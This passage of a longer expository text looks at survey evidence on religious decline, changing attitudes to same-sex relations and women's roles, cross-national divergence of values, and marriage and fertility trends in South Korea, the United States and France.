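The most religious countries tend to be poorer, with higher birth rates and faster-growing populations. Stolz and colleagues therefore think the world as a whole could become more religious in the short to medium term even while most countries become less so.

In Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali, the religious gap between younger and older adults is tiny or reversed. Stolz and colleagues conclude that these countries have not yet entered the secular transition, but the data would fit equally well if they never entered it.

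This makes the model hard to refute. Its supporters can count religious decline in a country as evidence for it, say that decline has yet to begin where there is no trend, and attribute a rise to a temporary disruption. Some scholars doubt that any general mechanism exists and prefer to speak of "multiple secularities", each with its own history. The evidence against the model would be stronger if religion stopped declining from one cohort to the next in a rich, stable country well into the process. Some observers think this is happening in the United States.

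### The United States by birth cohort

Pew surveyed American adults about religion in 2007, 2014 and 2023–24, with more than 35,000 respondents each time. The full report on the latest survey (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results by decade of birth. All figures are percentages.

| Born | Christian, 2007 | Christian, 2014 | Christian, 2023–24 | No religion, 2007 | No religion, 2023–24 |
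|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 or earlier | 86 | 83 | 80 | 10 | 13 |
| 1950s | 80 | 78 | 75 | 14 | 17 |
| 1960s | 80 | 77 | 73 | 15 | 21 |
| 1970s | 75 | 68 | 63 | 20 | 29 |
| 1980s | 68 | 58 | 53 | 26 | 37 |
| 1990s | – | 56 | 46 | – | 44 |
| 2000–2006 | – | – | 46 | – | 43 |
| All adults | 78 | 71 | 62 | 16 | 29 |

In the latest survey, 80 percent of the oldest adults were Christian, compared with 46 percent of the youngest, who were roughly two generations younger. The Christian share also fell within every cohort, by 5 points among people born in the 1950s and by 15 among those born in the 1980s. Many American adults therefore left Christianity after growing up, which does not fit well with a model in which the change comes mainly through children.

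Pew conducted its first two surveys by telephone and its third mostly online or on paper. People answer some questions differently when no interviewer is listening, so Pew ran a separate telephone survey alongside the third to check which questions it could compare. It found that the answers on affiliation, prayer and belief in God were comparable, but those on attendance were not. Pew's earlier telephone polls, which all used the same method, had shown monthly attendance falling from 54 percent in 2007 to 45 percent by 2018–19.

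Americans pray more as they age. In the General Social Survey, 36 percent of people born in the 1960s prayed daily when they were entering adulthood, and 64 percent did by the late 2010s. But the same survey shows no sign that people become more likely to name a religion as they age, and little sign that they become more likely to believe in God or attend services regularly. Ageing therefore cannot explain why older Americans are more likely than younger ones to name a religion, although it may explain some of the gap in prayer.

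The decline was also much steeper among liberals than among conservatives. Between 2007 and 2023–24, the Christian share of self-described liberals fell from 62 to 37 percent, while among conservatives it fell from 89 to 82 percent. Better medicine and social insurance can hardly explain a difference this large, because liberals and conservatives live under the same institutions. Perhaps liberals came to associate Christianity with conservatives. Or some people who left religion may have started calling themselves liberal, which the surveys can't show because they did not follow the same individuals.

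Supernatural belief has changed much less than affiliation. In the 2023–24 survey, 82 percent of adults aged 18 to 24 said that people have a soul or spirit besides the body, compared with 86 percent of all adults. So the large change among young Americans is in their ties to organised religion, and the affiliation figures don't measure how many have stopped believing in anything beyond the physical world.

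### The levelling-off since 2020

The long decline has paused in the 2020s. According to Pew Research Center's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (2026), 71 percent of adults named a religion in 2020 and 70 percent did in 2026. Daily prayer went from 48 to 47 percent, and monthly attendance from 33 to 34 percent. The polling organisation PRRI (2026), which interviewed a random sample of 40,000 adults during 2025, found 28 percent with no religion, almost the same as the year before. In Gallup's polls, however, the share with no religion reached a record 24 percent in 2025, after staying at 21 or 22 percent from 2021 to 2024, according to the news site Zeale.

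*Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025) shows that each cohort has also been stable since 2020. Among the oldest adults, 84 percent named a religion in 2020 and 83 percent in 2025, and among people born between 1995 and 2002 the share went from 57 to 55 percent. So adults have stopped leaving religion in large numbers, at least for now.

Younger cohorts are still replacing older ones, but the effect over six years would be small. A little over 1 percent of American adults die each year, and the young adults who replace them are about 25 points less likely to name a religion. That lowers the national share who do by roughly 0.3 points a year, or nearly 2 points between 2020 and 2026. An annual survey of about 5,000 people could easily miss a change that small, so six flat years do not show that the generational decline has ended. According to Pew Research Center, the pause can last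 only if today's young adults become more religious as they age or later cohorts are more religious than their parents.

### Reports of a revival among the young

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on surveys by the polling company YouGov. It claimed that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8 percent of adults in 2018 to 12 percent in 2024, and from 4 to 16 percent among people aged 18 to 24, as Premier Christian News reported.

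YouGov's respondents are people who have signed up to take surveys. For the British Social Attitudes survey, the research institute NatCen instead uses a probability sample, drawn at random from a list of people or addresses that covers nearly the whole population. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 5 percent of people aged 18 to 34 attended a Christian service weekly in 2017 and 4 percent did in 2025, and that the figure never rose above 5 percent in between. Among people aged 70 and over, weekly attendance fell from 18 to 9 percent. A congregation might therefore look younger only because it had lost older members.

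NatCen's trend also has a weakness. NatCen moved from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires in 2020, so some of the fall it attributes to the pandemic may come from people answering more frankly on a screen. But the method did not change from 2020 to 2025, and weekly attendance among the young stayed between 3 and 5 percent. Voas has also pointed to the large denominations' own attendance counts, which Pew Research Center notes have recovered from their pandemic lows but are still below earlier levels.

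The Bible Society retracted its report in March 2026, after YouGov acknowledged that some of the answers appeared to be fraudulent and that it had not switched on some of its quality controls. A few false respondents can greatly distort the figure for a rare behaviour. Suppose 4 percent of young people go to church, but one in ten of the "young people" in a sample is an impostor who answers at random and says yes half the time. The survey will show 8.6 percent, more than double the true figure. YouGov took responsibility, but Voas told a briefing that the Bible Society shared the blame and that the findings had been "too good to be true", according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026).

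The Bible Society then published other evidence, including the claim that young Christians practise their religion more than older Christians do. NatCen also finds a gap, of about six points in monthly attendance, but it was seven points before the pandemic. Among people under 35, 25 percent now call themselves Christian, compared with 52 percent of people aged 55 and over. A likely reason young Christians attend more is that young people who don't attend have mostly dropped the label, while many older people who don't attend have kept it.

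The American evidence for a revival is better because it comes from probability samples. Pew Research Center found that 41 percent of adults born between 2004 and 2008 attend services at least monthly, compared with 27 percent of those born between 2000 and 2003 and 33 percent of the public. The youngest group is also more likely than the next oldest to pray daily, consider religion important and have a religious affiliation. Pew had not previously found the youngest adults clearly ahead on all four measures, according to RELEVANT, a Christian magazine. The 41 percent figure is based on 443 people, so the true share could be from about 35 to 47 percent.

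Apart from attendance, this group is not especially religious. Only 34 percent pray daily and 59 percent name a religion, compared with 48 and 71 percent of adults born before 2000. Attendance should fall first in the P-I-B sequence, but here it has held up best. Young men account for much of this. Christian Today's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* reports attendance of 47 percent for men and 35 percent for women, a reversal of the usual pattern.

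Smith suggests that the youngest adults often look religious because many may follow their family's customs until they leave home. More than half of Americans aged 18 to 24 live with their parents. This explanation agrees with the twin studies, in which the family's influence on religiousness faded after adolescence. An earlier group also looked more religious when young. In 2014, monthly attendance was 5 points higher among people born between 1992 and 1996 than among those born between 1984 and 1991, but by 2023–24 it was 3 points lower.

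Other records show no sign of a broad return either. The American Time Use Survey asks people to list what they did the previous day, hour by hour, which gives them less reason to exaggerate their churchgoing than a direct question about it does. Among those born between 1995 and 2003, 11 percent reported going to a service on a Sunday in 2021, and 10 percent did in 2024, though these figures leave out people born from 2004 on. Conversion to Christianity is also rare. Among adults aged 18 to 24 in Pew's 2023–24 survey, 5 percent had become Christians after growing up in another religion or none, while 26 percent had grown up Christian and left.

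## Attitudes to same-sex relations and to the roles of women and men

American views on same-sex relations have changed much faster than American religion, and they have changed among people of every age. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, examined 483 attitude questions that the General Social Survey had repeated over at least ten years. The median change between a question's first and last use was 5.4 percentage points. Support for letting same-sex couples marry rose by more than 47 points, from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016, the largest change of any question. Most attitudes changed little. For example, 48.9 percent of Americans in 1972 supported legal abortion for a woman too poor to afford more children, compared with 43.9 percent in 2016.

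### The American record

Since 1973 the General Social Survey has also asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, sometimes wrong or not wrong at all. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reports that 11.8 percent chose "not wrong at all" in 1973 and 13.6 percent in 1990. By 2018 the share was 58.3 percent, so nearly the whole rise took place in 28 years, about the length of one generation. *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality*, by NORC's Tom Smith (2011), reports that in 2010, 44 percent said "always wrong", 41 percent said "not wrong at all", and only 11 percent chose one of the middle answers.

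Gallup asks a simpler question, whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. When it first asked, in 1996, 27 percent said yes. The later percentages in the table come from Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*, its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) and Lotz's *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

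| | 2004 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42 | 71 | 68 | 65 |
| Democrats | 54 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Independents | 48 | 73 | 76 | 67 |
| Republicans | 22 | 55 | 41 | 37 |

In 1988, about 7 in 10 Americans opposed same-sex marriage, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans, according to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*. The article puts support at 63 percent in the latest General Social Survey. Party now divides Americans on the issue much more than age does. The Christian Post's *Republicans' support for same-sex marriage drops ahead of 10th anniversary of Obergefell* (2025) reports that 79 percent of adults under 35 and 60 percent of those aged 55 and over supported same-sex marriage in Gallup's 2025 poll. The gap between these age groups was 19 points, compared with 47 points between the parties.

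### How much of the rise came from older cohorts

Kranjac and Wagmiller split the rise in acceptance into change within cohorts and cohort replacement. They fitted a straight-line formula to the answers of 39,772 people:

share saying "not wrong at all" = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The slope b is the rise in acceptance per calendar year among people born at the same time. Multiplying b by the number of years between the first and last survey gives the change within cohorts. The slope c is the rise in acceptance for each later year of birth. Multiplying c by the difference between the average birth years in the two surveys gives the change due to replacement. The results, in percentage points, vary greatly by period.

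| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Over the whole period, change within cohorts made up 58 percent of the rise and cohort replacement 37 percent. The straight-line fits don't account for the other 5 percent. From 2002 to 2018, change within cohorts made up 79 percent of the rise. Before 1991 the average hardly moved because more tolerant cohorts were reaching adulthood while existing cohorts were becoming less tolerant.

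The split depends somewhat on method. When Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four answers instead of only "not wrong at all", the two shares were closer, at 52 and 45 percent. When they allowed for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the replacement effect shrank by almost half, while the effect within cohorts hardly changed. Later cohorts were therefore more accepting partly because they differed from earlier ones in these characteristics.

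Rosenfeld found that every generation was growing more hostile to gay sex until about 1990, and that the trend reversed around 1992 in generations whose average ages were then about 60, 40 and 20. The share of all adults calling gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4 percent in 1991 to 66.1 percent in 1993, whereas answers to the median question in the survey shift by about a quarter of a point a year.

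According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes*, Pew Research Center polls from 2003 and 2013 found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 17 to 31 percent among people born from 1928 to 1945, and from 51 to 70 percent among those born after 1980. The younger group gained more percentage points, but the odds of support (supporters divided by everyone else) grew by a factor of about 2.2 in both groups.

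These surveys interview different people each time, and the decomposition formula cannot separate the effects of aging from those of events. A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, gives better evidence. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* (Clarke, Sibley and Osborne, 2026) used annual rounds of a New Zealand panel from 2014 to 2024, with 63,558 adults in 12 birth cohorts. Respondents rated how much they agreed that society should accept homosexuality on a scale from 1 to 7.

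The researchers compared three models. In the first, prejudice depends only on age, so a 50-year-old in 2014 should answer like a 50-year-old in 2024. In the second, cohorts start at different levels and then change at the same rate. In the third, cohorts also change at different rates, as they should if attitudes harden in early adulthood. The researchers had predicted that cohorts would follow different paths, but most cohorts, with members from their twenties to their eighties, showed similar declines in prejudice. Men and older people started out more prejudiced. The panel's weaknesses include its use of a single question and heavy dropout (28 percent of the original 2009 sample remained at the end). An earlier New Zealand analysis, also involving Clarke, had found that older people changed more slowly.

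Even so, upbringing cannot fully explain the change when people in their sixties change their moral views along with people in their twenties. Attitudes to same-sex relations therefore fit the drift reading better than religion does, although these adults were still learning. These attitudes may also be unusual. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, note that much opinion change comes from cohort replacement and that gay rights appear to be an exception.

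### The fall since 2022

Support has recently declined. Between 2022 and 2026, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by 18 points, and the share of Republicans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points, to 35 percent. Among all adults, moral acceptance dropped from 71 to 64 percent in 2023 and stood at 62 percent in 2026. Support for same-sex marriage also fell by 9 points among independents between 2025 and 2026. However, Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people a year, so a change of several points within one party could be due to chance.

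*LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States*, from the pollster PRRI, found a milder picture, with support in 2024 at 67 percent among all adults and 50 percent among Republicans. It also found that the share of adults under 30 who opposed letting businesses refuse service to gay people on religious grounds fell from 67 percent in 2015 to 61 percent in 2024.

Part of the Republican fall could come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party, but about half of them would have had to leave for departures alone to bring the figure from 55 to 37 percent. Switching parties cannot lower the national figure, which fell by 6 points. Cohort replacement would have raised it by about 2 points over the four years, if it continued at the pace Kranjac and Wagmiller found for 2002 to 2018 on their question. Unless the polls are inaccurate, some adults who accepted same-sex marriage in 2022 no longer do.

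Gallup notes that the fall came while conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes. Lawmakers in at least 11 states introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, and the Southern Baptist Convention voted to seek one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026). The share of Republicans who called changing one's gender morally acceptable fell at the same time, from 22 percent in 2021 to 5 percent in 2026. Opposition to one may have spread to the other, but the polls cannot show this because Gallup interviews new people each year.

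### What might have changed adults' minds

*Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) notes that researchers know far more about who supports same-sex marriage than about what changed anyone's view. Rosenfeld's main proposed explanation is contact with gay people. In *Newsweek* surveys, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6 percent in 1985 to 67 percent by 2008. This was largely because many gay people had come out to friends and family, which the AIDS crisis had hastened.

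After allowing for age, party, region and other characteristics, he estimated that having a gay friend multiplied a person's odds of supporting same-sex marriage by about 2.1, which would raise a 35 percent chance of support to 53 percent. This estimate may be too high, because gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be sympathetic. Even if it is right, contact would directly account for only about 8 points of increased support, since the share of people with a gay friend rose by about 44 points and having one raised a person's chance of support by at most about 18 points. Support rose by about 27 points between 1988 and 2008. Contact could have mattered more if it also changed what people without gay friends heard from others.

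It also does not easily explain the sudden turn around 1992. Rosenfeld connects that turn to Bill Clinton's presidential campaign, in which a major party's nominee for the first time spoke of gay people as part of the American community. People without personal experience of an issue tend to take their views from leaders, and until then American leaders had been uniformly hostile. Rosenfeld says the timing is suggestive but does not prove that Clinton caused the change. As president, Clinton signed laws against gay people's interests, including one that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages.

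Same-sex marriage became legal too late to start the trend, first in Massachusetts in 2004, but legalisation may have sped it up. Within-cohort change was about 0.9 points a year from 1991 to 2002 and about 1.3 points a year from 2002 to 2018. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, hostility rose in some states that had not passed such laws, according to a 2018 study cited by Kranjac and Wagmiller. They do not claim to have isolated any single cause, and they also mention gay characters on television and a shift in public debate from religion to civil rights.

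Money cannot explain the gay rights movement's success. In the early 1990s, the main national organisations opposing gay rights raised more than ten times as much as those supporting them, and in 2010 the supporters still raised barely a third as much as their opponents. Rosenfeld thinks the movement won by presenting same-sex couples as examples of love and commitment. In Massachusetts, campaigners introduced legislators to married same-sex couples from their districts, and some had never spoken to an openly gay person before.

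A legislator who always valued lasting marriages might have changed only their view of who could have one. Sarma and Hay would call this a change in position rather than in values. That explanation works less well for views on whether gay sex is wrong, because those views are themselves moral judgements.

### Women's work and leadership

Attitudes to women's roles began to change earlier. In 1937 a third of Americans told Gallup they would vote for a well-qualified woman for president, and by the end of the 1990s more than nine in ten said so. The General Social Survey asks people whether they agree that it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. About two-thirds agreed in 1977 and about one-third in 1994. Agreement then rose slightly, to about 40 percent in 2000, before falling to about a quarter by 2018.

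In 2011 David Cotter, Joan Hermsen and Reeve Vanneman examined the pause that began in the mid-1990s. Cohort replacement explained about half of the earlier move towards equality, but differences between cohorts did not explain the pause. They suggested that Americans had adopted a mixture of the two older views, in which women have an equal right to a career but are naturally better suited to raising children.

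The two sets of attitudes therefore changed at different times in the same population. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, Americans came to accept working wives but grew more hostile to gay sex. In the mid-1990s, change in attitudes to women's roles stalled just as change in attitudes to same-sex relations sped up. General prosperity or a general loosening of tradition would not easily produce this pattern, so the causes in people's surroundings must have been at least partly specific to each subject.

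Later cohorts of young Americans became more traditional on one question about family roles, while the adult average moved the other way. In 2018 Joanna Pepin and David Cotter reported on annual surveys of American students in their last year of high school. The share who agreed that the best family is one where the man earns the money and the woman looks after the home rose from 42 percent in 1994 to 58 percent in 2014. The students' support for women's equal opportunities at work remained high, so the shift concerned family life.

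Young men and women may also be separating politically. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that American women aged 18 to 30 were 30 percentage points more liberal than men of the same age, a gap that had opened in about six years. He found similar divisions in Germany, Britain and South Korea. The data scientist Allen Downey did not find the same widening in the General Social Survey. Calling oneself liberal is also different from holding a particular view about women's work. When Gallup asked directly about same-sex marriage in 2025, 73 percent of American women and 62 percent of men were in favour.

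### Inglehart's theory of scarcity and upbringing

Ronald Inglehart, who helped to devise the World Values Survey's two axes, offered the best-known general explanation of changes like these. His scarcity hypothesis is that people value most whatever is in short supply. His socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly reflect conditions before they became adults, so their priorities do not shift each time their circumstances change. Together these imply that a society's values lag behind its economy by decades, and change as people who grew up in safety replace those who grew up in hardship.

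Inglehart tested this by asking people to choose among four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. In his first surveys, conducted in six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, while the two groups were about equal in number among those born after the Second World War.

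Under the theory, a response that never changes can produce different values. Suppose everyone inherits the same disposition to care most about what they lacked as a child. A woman who went hungry at ten may still put prices and public order first at sixty, even if she is well off by then. Her granddaughter, who always had enough to eat but had little say over her own life, may put freedom first. In the notation v = f(g, e), the process f and the genes g are the same for both women, and only the surroundings e differ. Someone who had met only the grandmother's generation might have mistaken its priorities for human nature. By the same reasoning, the older priorities would return if a later generation grew up poor and afraid.

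Inglehart linked security to sexual tolerance through birth rates. He argued that in societies where many children die, people need large families, so they enforce norms that confine women to motherhood and condemn sex that cannot lead to children. Once parents can expect their children to survive, those norms lose their purpose and younger people begin to drop them.

Evidence from the United States raises two difficulties for this account. First, cohorts that grew up in the same prosperity transformed their views on same-sex marriage but barely changed their views on abortion. Second, adults of every age changed, although on this account their values should have been settled long before. In 2017 Inglehart and two colleagues addressed the second difficulty by proposing that new norms spread slowly at first, as younger cohorts replace older ones, until they become the majority view in part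 of society. Pressure to conform then starts to favour the new norms, and older people adopt them too.

This reply explains why attitudes changed so quickly, but it makes survey answers harder to interpret. If older adults accept same-sex relations because the people around them do, they may have changed their stated attitudes without changing their basic values. Such a change would also be easy to reverse in a group if its leaders and members turned against the norm, which would fit the recent fall in acceptance among Republicans.

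In 1993 Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor criticized the four-goal measure, arguing that people's choices depend more on their education and on economic conditions at the time of the survey than on conditions in their youth. When prices are rising fast, for example, more people choose fighting inflation as a goal, whatever their childhood was like.

### Values in 76 countries

If security produced the same response everywhere, values in countries that became equally rich should move in broadly the same direction. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested whether countries were becoming more alike, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average on a common scale, then the standard deviation of those averages in each survey round.

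The differences between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and most on those about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries increased by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94 percent on prostitution, by 61 percent on euthanasia, and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Average endorsement of tolerant views rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level in Asia and Africa.

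The survey added countries over the years, which alone could have increased the spread. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries also diverged between the 1990s and 2000s, but not significantly after that. Jackson and Medvedev warn that their samples may miss some groups, such as indigenous people, and that different questions could give a different result.

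Richer countries had moved further from the world's typical values. Of the national characteristics that Jackson and Medvedev tested, including inequality and political rights, only income per person significantly predicted this movement. The link held in Europe but was weaker in Asia and Africa. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over that period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Over the same years, neighbouring countries became more alike in their values.

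In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, Talhelm (2026) takes results like these to suggest that growing wealth can give people the means to live by values they already hold, so populations with different starting values grow further apart. Inglehart thought cultures would remain different while moving in the same direction along parallel paths, which would not widen the differences between them.

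Talhelm also compares Chinese provinces. Those that historically grew rice tend to be more collectivist than those that grew wheat, because rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour. The correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, while the country became much richer. With only about thirty provinces, this rise may be due to chance. He also cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which found that men and women differed more in risk-taking, patience and altruism in countries with higher incomes.

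Some of the worldwide divergence can be explained more simply by countries becoming more accepting at different times. When almost every country condemns homosexuality, the national averages are all near the bottom of the scale and cannot differ much. The averages must spread out as some countries become more accepting before others, even if all of them will eventually reach the same level. Stolz and colleagues described religious decline in this way, with countries starting at different dates along one path. Hong Kong fits this description because it moved in the same direction as Canada from a lower start.

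A single path does not explain attitudes to obedience as well. In Australia, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent in the country's first survey to 18 percent in the latest round. In Pakistan, it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

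## Marriage and childbearing

Most of the evidence on religion and sexual morality comes from what people tell interviewers. Governments also register births and marriages, so researchers can compare what people say about family life with what they do. In South Korea, the extreme case, the birth rate fell far below the number of children people say is ideal.

### Births and marriages since 1960

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her life. Demographers calculate it by adding up the average number of births per woman at each age from 15 to 49 in that year. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself.

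| | United States | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, 1960 | 3.65 | 2.73 | 5.98 |
| Children per woman, 2024 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Births outside marriage, 1960 | 5% | 6% | about 1% (1981) |
| Births outside marriage, 2020s | 40% | nearly 60% | about 5% |

The American, French and more recent Korean figures come from the national statistical offices. The Korean rate for 1960 is from Choe and Park (2005), in *Fertility Decline in South Korea*.

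In the United States and France, many couples stopped treating marriage as a condition for living together or having children. The median age of American brides rose from about 20 in 1960 to about 28 now. Pew Research Center found that in the mid-2010s, 59 percent of Americans aged 18 to 44 had lived with a partner outside marriage at some point, while 50 percent had ever married.

Koreans also marry later. Between 1960 and 2000, the average age at first marriage rose from 22.6 to 27.1 for women and from 26.4 to 30.0 for men. The share of women aged 20 to 24 who were single rose from 57 percent in 1970 to 89 percent in 2000. Few Koreans have children without marrying, so those who put off marriage usually put off children too. In the Human Fertility Database (2020), which compiles birth records from many countries, never-married women in the 2000 Korean census are assumed to have no children.

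Korean fertility fell from six children per woman in 1960 to replacement level in 1983. It fell to 1.47 in 2000 and to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world.

Postponement can make the rate look worse than it is. If every woman has two children but each cohort has them a little later than the last, fewer babies arrive in any one year, and the rate drops below two although no woman has a smaller family. Choe and Park therefore also calculated fertility from the share of women who go on to each further child:

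fertility = p₀ + p₀p₁ + p₀p₁p₂ + …

Here p₀ is the share of women who ever have a first child, p₁ the share of those mothers who have a second, and so on. If 80 percent of women have a first child, 80 percent of mothers have a second and 10 percent of mothers of two have a third, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.064, or about 1.5. For Korea in 2000, this method gives 1.60, compared with 1.47 by the usual one. Postponement of this kind therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the gap between 1.47 and 2.1. Most of the decline during the 1990s came from first births, and at that decade's rates more than a fifth of women would never have had a child.

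The rate has since recovered a little, to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. It reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026, and births in the first nine months were up 14.3 percent on the year before, the fastest growth since records began in 1981, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The statistics ministry credits a rise in marriages, a larger population in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. A larger population in their thirties can raise the number of births but hardly the fertility rate, which is calculated per woman at each age. A rate of 0.90 is still less than half the replacement rate.

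### Norms about family life

In 1962, about 85 percent of a group of mothers in the Detroit area agreed that almost all married couples who can have children ought to have them. The sociologist Arland Thornton reported in 1989 that when interviewers asked the same women again in 1980, about 43 percent agreed. Cohort replacement cannot explain the drop, because the same women answered both times. They had already had their families, so they were changing their view of what other couples should do. In the Netherlands, Noordhuizen, de Graaf and Sieben found in 2010 that public acceptance of couples who choose to stay childless had risen from about 20 to about 90 percent in thirty years.

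Divorce also became more acceptable to Americans, even as it became less common. In Gallup's polls, the share who call divorce morally acceptable rose from 59 percent in 2001 to 81 percent in 2022. The number of divorces fell from 5.3 per 1,000 people in 1981 to 2.4 in 2022, partly because fewer people marry. The divorce rate is therefore a misleading guide to how opinion changed.

South Korea's statistics ministry surveys about 34,000 people aged 13 and over about family life every two years. The share who say people should marry fell from 56.8 percent in 2014 to 48.1 percent in 2018, then rose to 55 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *More Koreans want to marry, but financial hurdles remain* (2026). The share who say married couples should have children reached 70.2 percent, the highest since the ministry first asked in 2018. Although Koreans have lately become slightly more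 traditional about whether to marry and have children, they have grown steadily more accepting of other family arrangements. Qazinform's *Nearly 70% of South Koreans support couples living together without marriage* reports that acceptance of cohabitation rose from 45.9 percent in 2012 to 67.8 percent in 2026, and acceptance of having children outside marriage from 22.4 to 38.1 percent. Few couples have actually had children outside marriage.

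Many young Koreans seem to no longer see marriage as a duty, though most still want to marry. *More Koreans say people should marry, but money remains top barrier* (Jun, 2026) reports that 43.9 percent of never-married men and 29.9 percent of never-married women think people should marry. In another survey that year, of people aged 20 to 39, 81.4 percent of Koreans were interested in marriage, compared with 57.6 percent of Japanese (*81% of Koreans want to marry, compared to 58% of Japanese*, The Korea Times, 2026).

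### The ideal number of children

Korean interviewers have asked about the ideal number of children since the 1960s, so the answers can be compared with the birth rate.

| | Children per woman | Ideal number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 6.0 | 4 | +2.0 |
| About 1971 | 4.5 | 3.7 | +0.8 |
| About 1980 | 2.8 | 2.6 | +0.2 |
| About 2001 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| 2012 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
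| 2026 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −1.0 |

The ideal family sizes up to 1980 come from Choe and Park. The 2001 figure is the average answer in the World Values Survey's Korean sample, in which 54 percent chose two children and 30 percent chose three (IHSN, *Ideal size of the family (V108)*). The 2012 figure is from an essay on Korean families published by Tudor Rose, and the latest is from the ministry's 2026 survey. Differences of a few tenths between rows mean little, because the early surveys interviewed women, often only married ones, while the later ones include men and teenagers.

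In the early 1960s Korean women were having two more children than they thought ideal, and now they have one fewer. Between then and 1980 the birth rate fell by about 3.2 children. The ideal fell by 1.4, and the other 1.8 came from women no longer having more children than the ideal. Since 1980 the birth rate has fallen by another 1.9, of which the decline in the ideal matches about 0.7. The remaining 1.2 is the gap that has opened on the other side. Behaviour changed most independently of ideals between 2012 and 2023, when the rate dropped from 1.3 to 0.72 and the ideal stayed close to two. (This arithmetic describes the gap and does not explain it, since people may adjust their ideal to the family they already have.)

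In 1967, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup that the ideal family had three or more children. By 1977 only 36 percent did, and by 2023 the share had risen again to 45 percent. During the last part of that rise, from 2007 to 2023, the American fertility rate fell from 2.1 to 1.6 births per woman.

A woman's stated ideal number of children is a weak measure of how many she wants, because she can think two ideal for families in general and want none herself. The Korea Times' *UN report shows Korean women least inclined to have kids* (2025) reports that Korean women rated their willingness to have children at 1.58 out of 5, the lowest among the major countries in the study. So interest in having children may have fallen, especially among women, even though the ideal has held steady.

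### New wishes or new circumstances

Contraception explains much of the early decline, because it let women have the number of children they already wanted. About 20 percent of ever-married Korean women were using it in 1966, and 79 percent were by 2000. Abortion was also common. By 1971, 38 percent of married women aged 35 to 39 had had at least one.

But the ideal number of children was also falling, as the government intended. Its family planning programme, which began in 1962, aimed to lower the desired number to three. In the 1970s the slogan was "Sons or daughters, stop at two and raise them well", and from 1986 campaigners told Koreans that even two were too many for a crowded country. The government also gave financial incentives to couples who accepted sterilisation after one or two children. Choe and Park think women responded to these policies to a large extent, though they cannot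 separate the programme's effect from those of other changes. Income per person rose from $79 in 1960 to $10,841 in 2000, and girls' enrolment in senior high school rose from about 20 percent in the mid-1960s to 95 percent. In 2005 the government set out to raise the fertility rate to 1.6 by 2010 but never reached that target, which suggests that campaigning alone did not cause the earlier fall.

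Lower child mortality is another possible explanation, since parents who expect to lose a child may plan a larger family. In 1960 one Korean baby in 12 died within a year, and in 2000 one in 167 did. At the 1960 rate, about 3.7 of every four babies would survive infancy on average. A couple in 2000 would still have needed nearly four births to end up with that many children. Fewer infant deaths can therefore explain only a small part of a fall in the ideal from four to two, unless parents had planned many extra births in case they lost more children than average.

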